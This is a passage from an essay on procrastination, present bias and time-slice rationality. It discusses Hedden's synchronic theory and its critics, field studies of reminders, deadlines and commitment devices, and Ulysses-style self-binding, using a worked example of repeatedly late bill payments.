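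Rapid forgetting might be detectable because payments would tail off between deadlines, but a mix of prompt and slow payers could produce the same pattern. Heffetz and colleagues also cite Heidhues and Strack's proof that, with a single deadline, researchers cannot separate present bias from the distribution of effort costs if that distribution can take any form.

A reminder letter is a better test because, in this model, it affects only people who have forgotten. New York City used to add the first penalty to an unpaid parking ticket after day 30 but not send its first letter until day 40. In June 2012, it began sending the letter on day 20. *Reminders Work, but for Whom?* (Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider, 2022) used this change to measure how people respond to reminders. *When a Nudge Can Hurt the Disadvantaged*, from the Smith School of Business, reports that 46 percent of people paid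 with the earlier letter and 36 percent with the later one, based on 6.6 million tickets issued between 2011 and 2013. In a five-week trial of four versions of the letter, the wording hardly mattered, which is what we would expect if the letters worked mainly by reminding people of the ticket.

People with several tickets tended to behave the same way each time. Sending the letter earlier raised payment by 15 percentage points among those who usually paid promptly, but by only one point among those who usually responded least. The second group responded more to a later letter that threatened to tow or immobilize their cars. Forgetting doesn't seem to be their main problem, and Schneider suggests that some of them lacked money or were under too much pressure to deal with a ticket. A big enough penalty would work on Ruth too, since a late fee above 16 would weigh more than 8 on the due date.

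Tax returns provide better evidence of present bias. Martinez, Meier and Sprenger (2017), in *Procrastination in the Field*, studied 22,526 low-income people in Boston who filed between 2005 and 2008. Most were due refunds, so filing later meant getting their money later. The researchers estimated when people would file if they discounted at a constant rate and the effort of filing varied from day to day. About 80 percent more people filed in the last week than this model predicted, and a fairly small present bias could account for the excess.

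Because a rush before a deadline can have other causes, Martinez and colleagues added two checks. First, the 2008 stimulus payments gave people a reason to file sooner, and recipients filed about two days earlier. The present-bias model predicted this well. The constant-rate model required people to be so impatient that they should not have responded at all. Second, the researchers had 1,114 filers choose between sooner and later payments of money. Those whose choices showed present bias filed especially late compared with the constant-rate prediction. The effort of keeping track would not easily explain this link, because it could make someone prefer money now in the experiment but should also make her file early. The researchers saw when people filed but not when they had planned to, a gap they describe as usual in field data.

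### Penalties for borrowers who keep to their plans

Late penalties in credit contracts may not show whether borrowers are present-biased. In a 2010 model by the economists Heidhues and Kőszegi, present-biased borrowers sign contracts with good terms for early repayment, then repay late and pay a penalty. But Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, derive similar penalties for borrowers with time-consistent preferences.

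Their borrower's patience varies randomly from one period to the next. She plans what to do at each level of patience and follows the plan. When she signs, she wants the contract to be most generous if she turns out to be patient, since later consumption will then be worth more to her. But she would also be tempted to claim the generous option when impatient, so the lender makes that option pay out late and offers money sooner on worse terms. She takes the worse terms when she is impatient, as she planned. She does so even if she knew the odds from the start, and in that case a regulator facing the same constraints as the lenders could not make her better off.

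At one extreme, the model exactly reproduces the naive present-biased borrower, who is certain that she will be patient in future and never is. We cannot tell from her behavior whether she has time-inconsistent preferences or only a false belief about her patience. We would have to ask her in advance what she wants to happen if she turns out to be impatient. Ruth wants her bill paid on time even then, while Chatterjee and Garrett's borrower is content to let her impatient self decide.

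### A bill that nobody is thinking about

A cardholder who forgets a bill doesn't weigh the effort of paying against the late fee. She might pay at once if someone reminded her on the due date, so her preferences that day can't explain why she didn't pay. The explanation has to include how she came to forget the intention she formed when the bill arrived.

This is less of a problem for the view that all requirements of rationality are synchronic. Its defenders can say that the self on the due date had forgotten the bill, and that neither self need have made a mistake, since forgetting isn't usually irrational. They can treat learning similarly, because last month's fee affects this month's payment through a memory that the cardholder has now. But they then have to explain the payment partly by her memory and attention, which a list of her preferences on each due date would leave out.

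The forgetful cardholder also has no preference for paying late that a binding arrangement would need to overcome. A phone alert would be enough for her, whereas Ruth would read the alert and still pay late.

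## Fickle Frank: the argument for judging each moment separately

Hedden imagines a physicist, Fickle Frank, who keeps changing his mind about quantum mechanics. At breakfast Frank is fairly sure that the Everett interpretation is right and there are many universes. By mid-morning he accepts the Copenhagen interpretation, at lunch the de Broglie-Bohm theory, and by afternoon tea he is convinced that some sort of hidden-variable approach must be right. He has learned nothing new all day. Meanwhile, physicists at a conference in Frankfurt hold at least as many views. Frank seems irrational for disagreeing with himself, although nobody thinks the physicists at the conference are irrational merely for disagreeing with one another.

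Hedden denies that one person's beliefs at different times must agree in a way that different people's beliefs need not. If they did have to agree in this way, we might have a similar complaint against Ruth, who disagrees with herself about the same bill. But Hedden thinks the physicists in Frankfurt may disagree because they have different evidence, not because they are different people. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does from breakfast to tea, they would have to agree too.

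### Synchronicity and Impartiality

Hedden calls the two parts of time-slice rationality *Synchronicity* (every rational requirement concerns a single moment) and *Impartiality* (your past and future selves count as other people do). Synchronicity rules out the requirement that Frank believe in many universes at lunch because he did at breakfast. It also rules out a weaker requirement that would let him hold either belief at either time and forbid only switching between them.

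A rule can satisfy Synchronicity and still violate Impartiality. For example, the rule "Believe whatever you now think you believed yesterday" concerns only your present state of mind, but it gives your own past opinions an authority it doesn't give to your neighbour's opinions.

Hedden's main argument for both theses uses a science-fiction case. A woman, Pre, steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans her body, destroys it and builds two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither. Suppose that Lefty reads a weather report. According to Hedden, we can work out how confident she should be of rain from her evidence, including anything she seems to remember, without knowing whether she is Pre. But if a requirement ties people's beliefs to their own earlier beliefs,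 it applies to Lefty only if she is Pre, and we would have to solve the problem of personal identity before we could advise her about the weather. He concludes that requirements of rationality do not refer to personal identity.

A defender of diachronic requirements could appeal instead to psychological continuity, which Pre has with both duplicates. Hedden replies that continuity comes in degrees, and he doubts that anyone could turn a partial connection with an earlier self into a precise constraint on belief. He also sees no reason why continuity should matter, since Lefty's continuity with someone who expected rain is not, in general, evidence of rain.

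The argument is less secure for plans than for beliefs. Lenman reports that Hedden acknowledges that, on a common understanding of morality, what promises require depends on who is the same person as whom. Hedden can separate morality from rationality or adopt a utilitarian morality that ignores the boundaries between persons. But if Sun is right that a resolution binds in the way a promise does, whether Lefty must keep Pre's resolutions may depend on whether she is Pre.

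Hedden has another argument, which supports only Synchronicity. He suggests that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given your perspective, and that your perspective at a time consists of your mental states at that time. If so, what you ought to think today cannot depend directly on what you thought yesterday. Hedden does not assume that you can always tell what your mental states are, but Doody gives a version of the argument that does depend on access. "Buy the winning lottery ticket" is useless advice to someone who can't tell which ticket will win, and a rule about what you thought last year may be equally useless if you have forgotten.

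Hedden accepts some uncomfortable results. Suppose a man's racial bias makes him forget all the evidence against something he wants to believe, and the bias later disappears. What he still remembers supports the belief, so Hedden holds that neither the man nor his belief need be irrational any longer. Like anyone who forgets things, the man is now worse informed than he was.

### New rules for belief

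The best-known diachronic requirement is *Conditionalization*, the standard rule for revising credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. If P₀ gives your credences before you learn E and P₁ gives them afterwards, then for every hypothesis H

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E).

When you learn E, your new credence in H should equal your earlier credence in H on the supposition that E is true. Suppose you think your train has a 30 percent chance of being late, but an 80 percent chance if it snows. When you see snow, your credence that the train will be late should rise to 80 percent.

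Hedden illustrates the problem with this rule using a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. A fair coin decides whether you travel to Shangri La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, a false memory of the mountains replaces your real memory as you arrive. You go through the mountains, and on the way you are certain of it. Once you arrive, you would have the same memory whichever way you had come, so your credence that you came through the mountains should fall to 0.5. Conditionalization requires it to stay at 1, because you have learned nothing new about your route. Ordinary forgetting raises the same problem. Someone who is certain today that she had cereal for breakfast would have to remain certain years later, when she no longer remembers the meal.

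Hedden's replacement is *Synchronic Conditionalization*. Let P be the uniquely rational prior, the credences it would be rational to have before any evidence. If your total evidence now is E, your credence in H now should be P(H | E). This rule doesn't refer to an earlier self, but it still produces steady beliefs. If your evidence on Monday is E₁, your credences should be P(· | E₁). If you add E₂ on Tuesday, they should become P(· | E₁ and E₂), the same credences you would get by conditionalizing Monday's credences on E₂. The two rules give different results only when you lose evidence.

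The replacement depends on *Uniqueness*, the claim that a given body of total evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. Many philosophers reject this, pointing out that reasonable jurors can hear the same testimony and reach different conclusions. Hedden answers that jurors bring different memories and background knowledge into court, so their total evidence differs, and that a juror may fall short of ideal rationality without being unreasonable in the everyday sense. He adds that anyone who thinks a different belief would have been equally rational has to regard her own belief as an accident of her history.

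Given Uniqueness, at most one of Frank's four states of mind was rational, because he had the same evidence all day. He was therefore irrational on at least three occasions, and we can establish this without asking whether he stuck to an earlier view. If the evidence doesn't favour one interpretation, he should have been undecided throughout, and he was irrational all four times.

Hedden treats beliefs about one's future opinions in a similar way. Under the principle of *Reflection*, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, your credence in H, on the supposition that you will later have credence *n* in it, should already be *n*:

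P₀(H | P₁(H) = *n*) = *n*.

Adopting the opinions you expect to have later is often sensible. If you know that the test results in the envelope on your desk will make you optimistic about your health, you should be optimistic before you open it. But if you are going out drinking tonight, you shouldn't adopt the opinion of your driving that you expect to have by midnight. If we make exceptions for later selves who are irrational or have lost evidence, the principle no longer has much to do with later selves, since a weather forecaster who knows more than you do deserves the same deference. Hedden's replacement, *Expert Deference*, applies to anyone you take to be rational and to have strictly more evidence than you.

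A simple case shows why this kind of deference makes sense. Suppose your doctor has seen your test result and you haven't. You know that, of the three possible results, only A and B would give her a credence of 0.9 that you are healthy. You also know that you would reason from each result as she does. If you learn only that her credence is 0.9, you know that the result was A or B. Your own credence would be 0.9 given either result, so it should be 0.9 given that it was one of them.

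Lenman complains that nobody meets Hedden's definition of an expert, so the principle gives real people no advice. That seems right about the positive part of the principle. The negative part, that an opinion has no authority merely because you will hold it later, is easier to use. Lenman reports that Hedden also rejects deference to one's future preferences. So a month before the due date, Ruth has no duty to side with her later self, who will want to pay late.

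### The bookmaker's argument

The most powerful argument for Conditionalization is that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who breaks it. In Hedden's example, your credence in E is 0.5 and your credence in H given E is 0.75, but if you learn E, your credence in H will be 0.65. On Monday the bookmaker offers you a cent to accept bets 1 and 2. If E is true, he offers you another cent on Tuesday to accept bet 3.

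| What happens | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and H are true | +$25 | +$5 | −$35 | −$5 |
| E is true, H is false | −$75 | +$5 | +$65 | −$5 |
| E is false | $0 | −$5 | No offer | −$5 |

Without the extra cent, each bet is exactly fair by your credences at the time. The expected value of bet 1 is 0.5 × (0.75 × 25 − 0.25 × 75) = 0, and that of bet 3 is 0.65 × (−35) + 0.35 × 65 = 0. The extra cent makes each offer attractive, so you accept them all and lose about $5 whatever happens.

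Hedden compares your Monday and Tuesday selves to the two prisoners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if neither does. We don't usually conclude from this bad result that one of the prisoners was irrational. To conclude that one of your two selves was irrational, we would have to assume that one person's choices over time must meet a standard that two people's choices need not meet, and Hedden denies this. He also denies that "ought" applies to a whole series of actions, since nobody can perform a series unless their later selves cooperate.

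Unlike the prisoners, who don't care about each other, people usually care about their later selves. Hedden replies that if you ought to care about them, that concern belongs in your present preferences, and we don't need an extra rule against losing series. In the betting case, the two selves also want the same money and disagree only about which bets will pay. The reply blocks the bookmaker's argument, but it gives no independent reason to think that a series cannot be irrational. Hedden relies on Lefty and the argument from perspective for that.

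### Reasoning takes time

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, grants that present mental states may settle which beliefs you ought to have at each moment, but denies that rationality consists only of having those beliefs. Zeno argued that a flying arrow never moves, because at any instant it merely occupies its own space. Zeno's mistake was to look for motion in an instant. Similarly, nobody can disobey the order "Don't move!" at a single instant, but people can disobey it over a second or two. Podgorski thinks that some requirements of rationality are like that order and govern processes, such as forming a belief.

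In one example, a compulsive liar called Minnie has promised to come to a man's birthday party. She believes that breaking a promise made on the thirteenth of the month will bring a curse on her, and today is the thirteenth, so she will come. The man starts to form a belief about whether she will. Just as he completes it, he forgets the date, and his remaining evidence suggests that she won't come. But to conclude at that moment that she won't, he would have had to ignore excellent evidence while he was still reasoning.

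In another example, lightning interrupts someone halfway through reasoning. Elsewhere, lightning puts a second person's brain into exactly that halfway state, and she completes the reasoning. The first person's mental states followed by the second person's form the same sequence as those of someone who reasoned normally from start to finish. Yet neither of them formed a belief in response to the evidence.

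This approach also gives Podgorski an answer about Lefty that doesn't depend on whether she is Pre, because requirements on processes concern how mental states cause one another.

Hedden finds the cases unconvincing but accepts that there may be requirements on reasoning. He would treat them as derivative, so that a way of reasoning is rational only to the extent that it tends to help people meet the synchronic requirements. He could then call the reasoning about Minnie good even though the belief it produced had lost its support. He could also explain what is wrong with Lenman's Professor Lucky, who forms her beliefs and decisions at random and, by fantastic luck, gets every one of them right. She passes every test based only on results, but Lenman thinks she is plainly not rational. On Hedden's derivative view, her method is bad because forming beliefs and decisions at random does not tend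 to get them right.

Podgorski also doubts that Uniqueness shows Frank to be irrational. It does so only if Frank's evidence stays the same while his beliefs change. If people's evidence depends on what they believe or know, wild changes of belief may change the evidence too. If their evidence consists only of present experience, it is too limited to support much. This problem is limited in Hedden's story, because Frank changes his mind about how to interpret quantum mechanics but presumably not about the experimental results. If he also kept changing his mind about the results, it would be harder to use Uniqueness to show that he is irrational, even though he would seem less rational still.

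### Clashing evidence and unfinished plans

Cassell, in *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians*, accepts the case for synchronic rules for the sake of argument and asks whether the proposed rules work. Suppose a parked car looks blue under a street lamp, so you learn that it is blue. A minute later, in better light, it looks green, so you learn that it is not blue. If you still remember the first look, Hedden's rule includes both propositions in your total evidence, and you can't conditionalize on a contradiction.

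Hedden could avoid the clash by counting only truths as evidence, or by holding that you learned only how the car looked each time. Cassell objects that Hedden's rule would then no longer work with almost any theory of evidence, which Hedden claims as an advantage. Discarding the memory whenever there is a clash would be arbitrary, since the later look may be the mistaken one. Cassell's remedy is to weight each piece of evidence by how reliable you now think it is. Hedden could seemingly accept this repair, because what you now think of your evidence is part of your present state of mind.

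Cassell also examines Christopher Meacham's 2010 proposal, which doesn't need a uniquely rational prior. You take each set of credences you might have had earlier, work out what credence it supports given your new evidence, and average the results, weighting each by how likely you now think it is that you had that set. If you are 70 percent sure that your earlier credences support 0.9 for H, and 30 percent sure that they support 0.4, your credence should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

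Meacham's rule captures the usual complaint about Frank better than Hedden's does. At mid-morning Frank remembers what he thought at breakfast and has learned nothing since, so he should still think it. But the rule gives Frank's beliefs about his own past opinions a role it doesn't give his beliefs about other physicists' opinions, so it fits Synchronicity but not Impartiality. Cassell objects that it doesn't help people who have no idea what their earlier credences were.

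Plans raise a different difficulty. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes how a partial plan settles some questions about the future and so raises others about means. Snedegar's *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one requirement on reasoning is diachronic, namely the requirement to fill in the details of such plans. Suppose Tom decides in January to spend a week in Lisbon in June. He doesn't have to book a flight on any particular evening in January, and each evening he can sensibly put it off. But if June arrives and he has never thought about it, he seems to have gone wrong somewhere between January and June.

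Snedegar also explores a synchronic approach. It could fault Tom on the last evening he can book if he intends to go and knows he must book that night, but doesn't intend to book. This works less well if there is no last evening and the fare just rises gradually. According to Lenman, Hedden's book treats reasoning as a tool that limited creatures need and ideal ones might not, and compares stable intentions to a good memory, which is useful but not a requirement of rationality. On that view, Tom is badly equipped for travel but not irrational. Döring and Eker (2017), in *Rationality, time and normativity*, raise further objections, and Hedden (2017) responds to all these critics in *Replies to Döring and Eker, Snedegar and Lenman*.

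### Why people expect steadiness

Even if there are no basic diachronic requirements, it often seems that there are. Doody's explanation is that people want to tell a flattering yet plausible story about themselves, a desire Doody traces to their dependence on cooperation. People look for partners who are predictable and who don't lose bets, and someone who bets on her own future preferences and loses shows that even she can't predict what she will want. Seeming steady is therefore useful, and Doody suggests that social evolution has led people to desire it for its own sake, much as they like sweet things even when the sweetness comes from a calorie-free sweetener. The desire persists in private because people are also an audience for their own behaviour.

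For someone with this desire, a purely synchronic rule produces steady conduct, because finishing what she started usually makes a better story.

The account also predicts when people will feel no pressure to carry on. Suppose you rent a suit for a party because your idol will be there, and then hear that she isn't coming. You would now rather dress casually, but if you wear the suit, people can believe you wanted to wear one all along. If you rent a raincoat for a camping trip and the sun comes out, wearing it would fool nobody, so you feel no pressure to put it on.

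Doody tests the account on a case from Sartre. A student leaves his sick mother to fight the Nazis, completes his basic training and then goes home to her. He would have done better never to leave, but we judge him less harshly than the contestant who gave up her $50 voucher. Doody explains that the student's own story matters little compared with what is at stake for other people, that months passed between his decisions, and that such a choice can change what sort of person he wants to be. Sarah Moss, who also defends a synchronic view in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, takes our tolerance of some changes of heart as evidence for it. Doody is not persuaded, because someone who believes in diachronic requirements can hold that breaking them is sometimes forgivable.

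Doody's account fits choices better than beliefs. A contestant can take box B for the sake of her story, but Frank can't simply decide at lunch to believe what he believed at breakfast. Hedden still needs Uniqueness, or something like it, to explain what is wrong with Frank.

### The verdict on the late fee

Hedden can call Frank irrational because the evidence determines what Frank ought to believe. It is less clear that anything determines what Ruth ought to prefer. In his paper on belief, Hedden says that rationality doesn't require anyone to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a practical counterpart of Frank, Capricious Carrie, who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist, and so never finishes her degree. Each day she has a definite aim that fits her wish for a degree. The reviewer suggests that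 she may lack decisiveness rather than rationality.

If Ruth's preferences are like a taste in ice cream, Hedden does not fault her for the twelve late payments. Her monthly selves lose a total of 24, but none of them makes a mistake. She also meets the derivative requirements on reasoning, because her deliberation reliably leads her to the option that best serves her preferences on the day.

But Hedden doesn't think that all preferences are like tastes. Lenman reports that Hedden's book defends *Preference Uniqueness*, the view that a given body of evidence makes only one set of ultimate preferences rational. Ultimate preferences rank complete ways the world could be. Hedden's leading example is Parfit's man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. If it is irrational to ignore a pain because it will come on a Tuesday, it may also be irrational to give a fee half its weight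 because it will come next month. Ruth compares 8 with half of next month's 10. If the rational weight for next month were above 0.8, she would be making a mistake on every due date, and we could identify the mistake without looking at any other month.

Criticising Ruth in this way would require accepting a strong claim, and Lenman finds Hedden's argument for it far too quick. He also points out that Parfit's man seems irrational because he changes over time, ignoring Tuesday's pain until Tuesday comes and then minding it as much as anyone. Someone who didn't mind pain even on Tuesday itself would be very strange, but Lenman doubts that we could confidently call him irrational.

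Defenders of time-slice rationality can fault some versions of Ruth without appealing to Preference Uniqueness. Naive Ruth's optimism goes against her evidence, and Impartiality makes the mistake easier to see, because she wouldn't believe a colleague who had the same record and made the same promise. Sophisticated Ruth would be irrational to refuse help that she wants at the time. If she turns down the guarantee of punctual payment in month 0, when it is worth 12 to her and offered for 5, she is choosing badly by the preferences she has at that moment.

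The desire for a good story gives Ruth only limited reason to pay on time. Her bank statements look like those of Paul, who thinks the late fee is a fair price for convenience, so she can pay late and pass for him. She has more to lose if she has announced that she will pay this bill on time. On the due date the effort outweighs the fee by 3, so she will pay on time if keeping her story intact is worth more than 3 to her.

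Sophisticated Ruth makes no false predictions and no announcements. If it is rational to give next month's costs only half weight, a defender of time-slice rationality can't fault her for paying late. The defender can then only advise her to arrange, well before the due date, for the payment to be made without her having to act.

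## Ulysses at the mast: binding by outside means

In Book 12 of the *Odyssey*, Circe warns Ulysses that his ship must pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and live, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When the song begins, he begs, but the crew row on until the ship is out of range and then untie him.

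The ropes prevent the later Ulysses from going to the Sirens. He could still command his crew to untie him, so the wax and the order guard against that. The scheme works even if the later Ulysses forgets his plan, disapproves of it or loses control of himself.

### Two strategies for an unreliable self

Strotz opened his 1956 paper with Ulysses's orders and described two strategies for people who see that they will abandon their plans. In *precommitment*, they make the later self comply, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty. In *consistent planning*, Strotz's name for sophisticated choice, they choose the best plan that their later selves will follow. Ulysses could have used consistent planning by taking a different route and never hearing the song.

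Suppose a saver has 120 to spend over three months and, like Ruth, gives every later month half the weight of the current one. Her satisfaction from a month's spending is the logarithm of the amount, so doubling the amount always adds the same satisfaction. She therefore wants to divide her money in proportion to the months' weights. In month 1 the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so her best plan is to spend 60, 30 and 30. In month 2, with 60 left, the weights are 1 and 0.5, so she wants to spend 40 and leave 20 for month 3.

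| Strategy | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive choice | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Consistent planning | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Precommitment (30 locked away until month 3) | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Foresight does not help her here. She knows that her later self will split whatever is left two to one, but with logarithmic satisfaction that split lowers the value of every possible remainder by the same amount, so she has no reason to leave more or less. Locking up 30 does help, adding half of ln(900/800), or about 0.059, to her satisfaction as she weighs it in month 1. She could pay about 3.5 of her 120 for the lock before the payment cancelled out that gain.

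Strotz thought that people routinely bind their later selves by outside means without calling it that. He mentioned Christmas clubs and insurance policies with poor returns. He took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He even counted debt, because a borrower who can't default has forced her later selves to pay.

### Why every theory allows it

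A preference-at-each-time theory can explain the mast without requiring either the earlier or the later Ulysses to act against his preferences or obey the other. The earlier Ulysses wants to hear the song and survive, and being tied to the mast lets him do both. The later Ulysses wants to go to the Sirens but can't, so he does what he most prefers among the options the ropes leave him.

Binding by outside means fits time-slice rationality just as well. If you expect a guest to drink your best whisky, you may sensibly lock the cabinet, and under Impartiality you can reason the same way about the person you will be at midnight. Dizikes reports in *Using reason, again and again* (2026) that Hedden thinks Odysseus (Ulysses's Greek name) is rational to chain himself up when he foresees that his later self will irrationally give in. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni also defends time-slice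 rationality, and suspects that people who rely on mere intentions miss the benefits of a real commitment because they could still have decided otherwise.

Hedden says people buy gym memberships hoping that their later selves will irrationally care about the money already spent and go to the gym to avoid wasting it. The mast holds Ulysses however well he reasons, but the membership fee should not influence someone who reasons perfectly, because the money is gone whether or not they exercise.

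The social theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example with his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. He thought Ulysses imperfectly rational, because a fully rational man wouldn't have needed the ropes. He also held that binding must set some process going in the outside world, so simply making up one's mind doesn't count. According to Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), Elster held this because he equated preferring an option with choosing it when it is on offer. On that view, nobody can act against a preference, so only an outside device can help.

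Verbeek retells the story with a Ulysses who passes a bar called the Sirens on his way home to dinner. Ulysses may expect a moment of weakness, in which he will drink against his better judgement. Or he may expect to change his mind when his friends call out, and sincerely judge that the bar is better. In that case, drinking would be rational according to the orthodox theory, and by taking another road home he would be preventing a rational choice by his later self. So someone may need an outside means of keeping to a plan even if neither his present self nor his later self is irrational.

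On Elster's 1979 definition, as Verbeek restates it, binding leaves the later self with only some of the options it would otherwise have had, and no new ones. Taking another road fits this definition, but Ana's $300 deposit doesn't quite, because it replaces "stay at the party and keep the money" with "stay and lose the money". Elster's later chapter, *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), counts more things as self-binding, including attaching penalties to options, delaying access to them and avoiding the knowledge that they exist.

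### What the ropes cost

Some binding devices cost money even when they work. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* cites Alfred Marshall's observation that poor people bought coal and alcohol in small amounts instead of keeping a cheaper bulk supply at home. If they did so to avoid using it up too fast, the extra money they paid was the cost of binding themselves. But some of them may not have had enough cash to buy in bulk.

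A larger drawback is the loss of flexibility. Strotz asked why people don't precommit more often, and answered that they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have. Suppose the saver has a one-in-ten chance of urgently needing her locked 30 in month 2, and being without it would be as bad for her as losing 40. Her expected loss from the lock is then 4, which is more than the 3.5 it is worth.

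One way to keep some flexibility is to have another person enforce the plan. A drinker can give a friend his car keys and tell him not to return them that night. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron notes that the arrangement then depends on the friend's judgement, so the drinker no longer fully controls it. Waldron imagines that the drinker's child falls ill at a party where everyone else is drunk or unlicensed. A friend who thinks for himself might hand back the keys, which would help in a real emergency but would also give the drinker a reason to argue for them when there isn't one.

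One self can also use a binding device against another. In a version of a case from Derek Parfit, a Russian nobleman of twenty is a fervent leftist who knows he will be a fervent rightist by sixty, when he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now that will give half of it to left-wing causes. At sixty he will be free to give the other half to right-wing causes. At each age he prefers to commit his half, whatever he does at the other age. The two gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would rather have kept the money, so the contract contributes to a diachronic loss even though it binds him perfectly.

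Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers. Each year the eldest decides how to divide the income from an estate, then dies, and the next brother takes over. The brother in charge might set up an irrevocable trust so that the others can't undo his choices. Strotz saw no neutral way to say whose wishes should count. Similarly, *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) argues that there is no uniform standard for ranking naive, precommitted and sophisticated agents. The saver's lock looks good in the table partly because the table is drawn up from her point of view in month 1, whereas her month 2 self wanted 40 and got 30.

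Strotz's one practical suggestion was to trust people to divide resources between two dates if both were at least a couple of years away, since the Mr Smith of 1956 has no special reason to favour the Mr Smith of 1960 over the Mr Smith of 1970. He was more worried about commitments that bring pleasure now and require sacrifice later. By that test, a savings plan that starts in two years is safer than a car loan with no payments for the first two months, though both bind a later self.

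### Managing oneself and governing oneself

Even when the ropes work and Ulysses is glad of them afterwards, Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, calls this successful self-management but denies that it is self-governance. A person governs herself at a given time if her plans, policies and values guide what she does and are coherent enough to count as her practical standpoint. To govern herself over time, she has to do this at each relevant moment. Ulysses fails this condition because the ropes determine where he goes while the Sirens sing.

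A deposit seems to leave more room for self-governance than a rope. At ten o'clock Ana can still weigh the party against her $300, and if she goes home, she does so because she thinks that best. But Bratman also requires the right connections between times, so the later choice has to carry out the earlier plan, and the agent has to intend, at least implicitly, to follow through on it. If Ana leaves only for the money, her Monday plan plays no part in her reasons, and she would have done the same if a stranger at the door had offered her $300 to leave.

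### Ulysses contracts

Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, since the man at the mast is still their captain and his later order contradicts his earlier one. Seneca described a similar case outside poetry, in which people who knew how they behaved when ill ordered others not to obey them in that state.

A *Ulysses contract* is a modern form of such an order. Someone with bipolar disorder, for example, may write while she is well that doctors should admit and treat her during a future episode, even if she then refuses. It is controversial because, unlike a locked savings account, it relies on other people using force on someone who is objecting.

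Those in favour argue that the person who wrote the contract knows from experience what an episode does to her judgement. Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed survey answers from 565 people in Britain with the condition and found that 82 percent endorsed the idea. Most of those who endorsed it said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. However, they were answering a survey, not refusing treatment on a ward.

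The case against binding is strongest when the later self may have changed her mind rather than lost her judgement. Verbeek illustrates the difference with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting and has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark expects to change in the same way, but he has no good reason to bind himself against it, since what is good for a boy of eleven may not be good for one of sixteen. Verbeek's Ulysses has reason to distrust his later judgement about the bar, but Mark has no such reason. The doctors have to decide whether their patient is more like Ulysses or Mark while she is telling them that she is well.

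Time-slice rationality gives the patient's doctors little help. On this view, she was rational to write the contract and may be rational to resist it, but the requirements of rationality apply to her at each time, not to her doctors. If her earlier self counts only as another person, the doctors need some further reason, probably a moral one, to follow her earlier instructions over her current ones.

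Andreou thinks that Ulysses contracts are also of interest in ordinary cases of temptation, especially those in which every self wants a goal reached but would rather leave the effort to the others. Ruth's twelve bills are such a case. A contract that made all her monthly selves pay on time would serve a preference they share, so whoever enforced it would have less reason to worry about siding with one self against another.

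### What happens when people are offered a rope

Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, studied 99 professionals who had to write three short papers for a course at MIT. One class got evenly spaced deadlines. The other could choose its own, with a grade penalty for each day late. There was no formal benefit to choosing a date before the end of the course, but most people did. The class that chose its own deadlines still got grades about three points lower than the class with fixed deadlines.

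Because the two classes might have differed in other ways, Ariely and Wertenbroch also randomly assigned 60 people to proofread three texts under different deadlines. People with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own came next, and those with a single final deadline found the fewest. Setting their own deadlines therefore helped people, but not as much as having someone else set evenly spaced ones. Bisin and Hyndman (2020) found in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* that students also wanted self-imposed deadlines, but the deadlines didn't seem to make them finish more tasks.

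Locked savings accounts have a better record. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients. The bank then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, so the only reason to choose it was the lock, and 202 people (28 percent) opened one. After a year, average savings in the group offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group, even though most people who received the offer had turned it down.

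Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tried a penalty instead of a lock, also in the Philippines. Smokers could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test. If they failed, the money went to charity. Only 11 percent of those offered this signed up, but the whole group, including those who declined, was 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test. The difference remained in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer helped only the small and unusual minority who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by roughly 3/0.11, or 27 percentage points.

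A penalty that is too small can leave people worse off than no penalty. Suppose Ruth agrees to pay an extra 4 the following month whenever she pays a bill late. On the due date, the fee and penalty total 14, but she counts them as only 7. Paying on time takes an effort of 8, so she still pays late and loses 14 instead of 10. She might well agree to this penalty if she were partly naive. For example, if she expected to give next month's costs a weight of 0.6, she would expect to count the 14 as 8.4 and so pay on time. If she were fully sophisticated, she would refuse and ask for a penalty above 6.

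John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied low-income bank clients in the Philippines who could open an account that required regular deposits. Clients who opened one chose their own penalty for stopping. The offer substantially raised savings in the group as a whole, but 55 percent of those who opened the account defaulted and paid the penalty. John attributes the defaults to many people choosing penalties too weak to hold them. People who seemed fully aware of their present bias were less likely to sign up.

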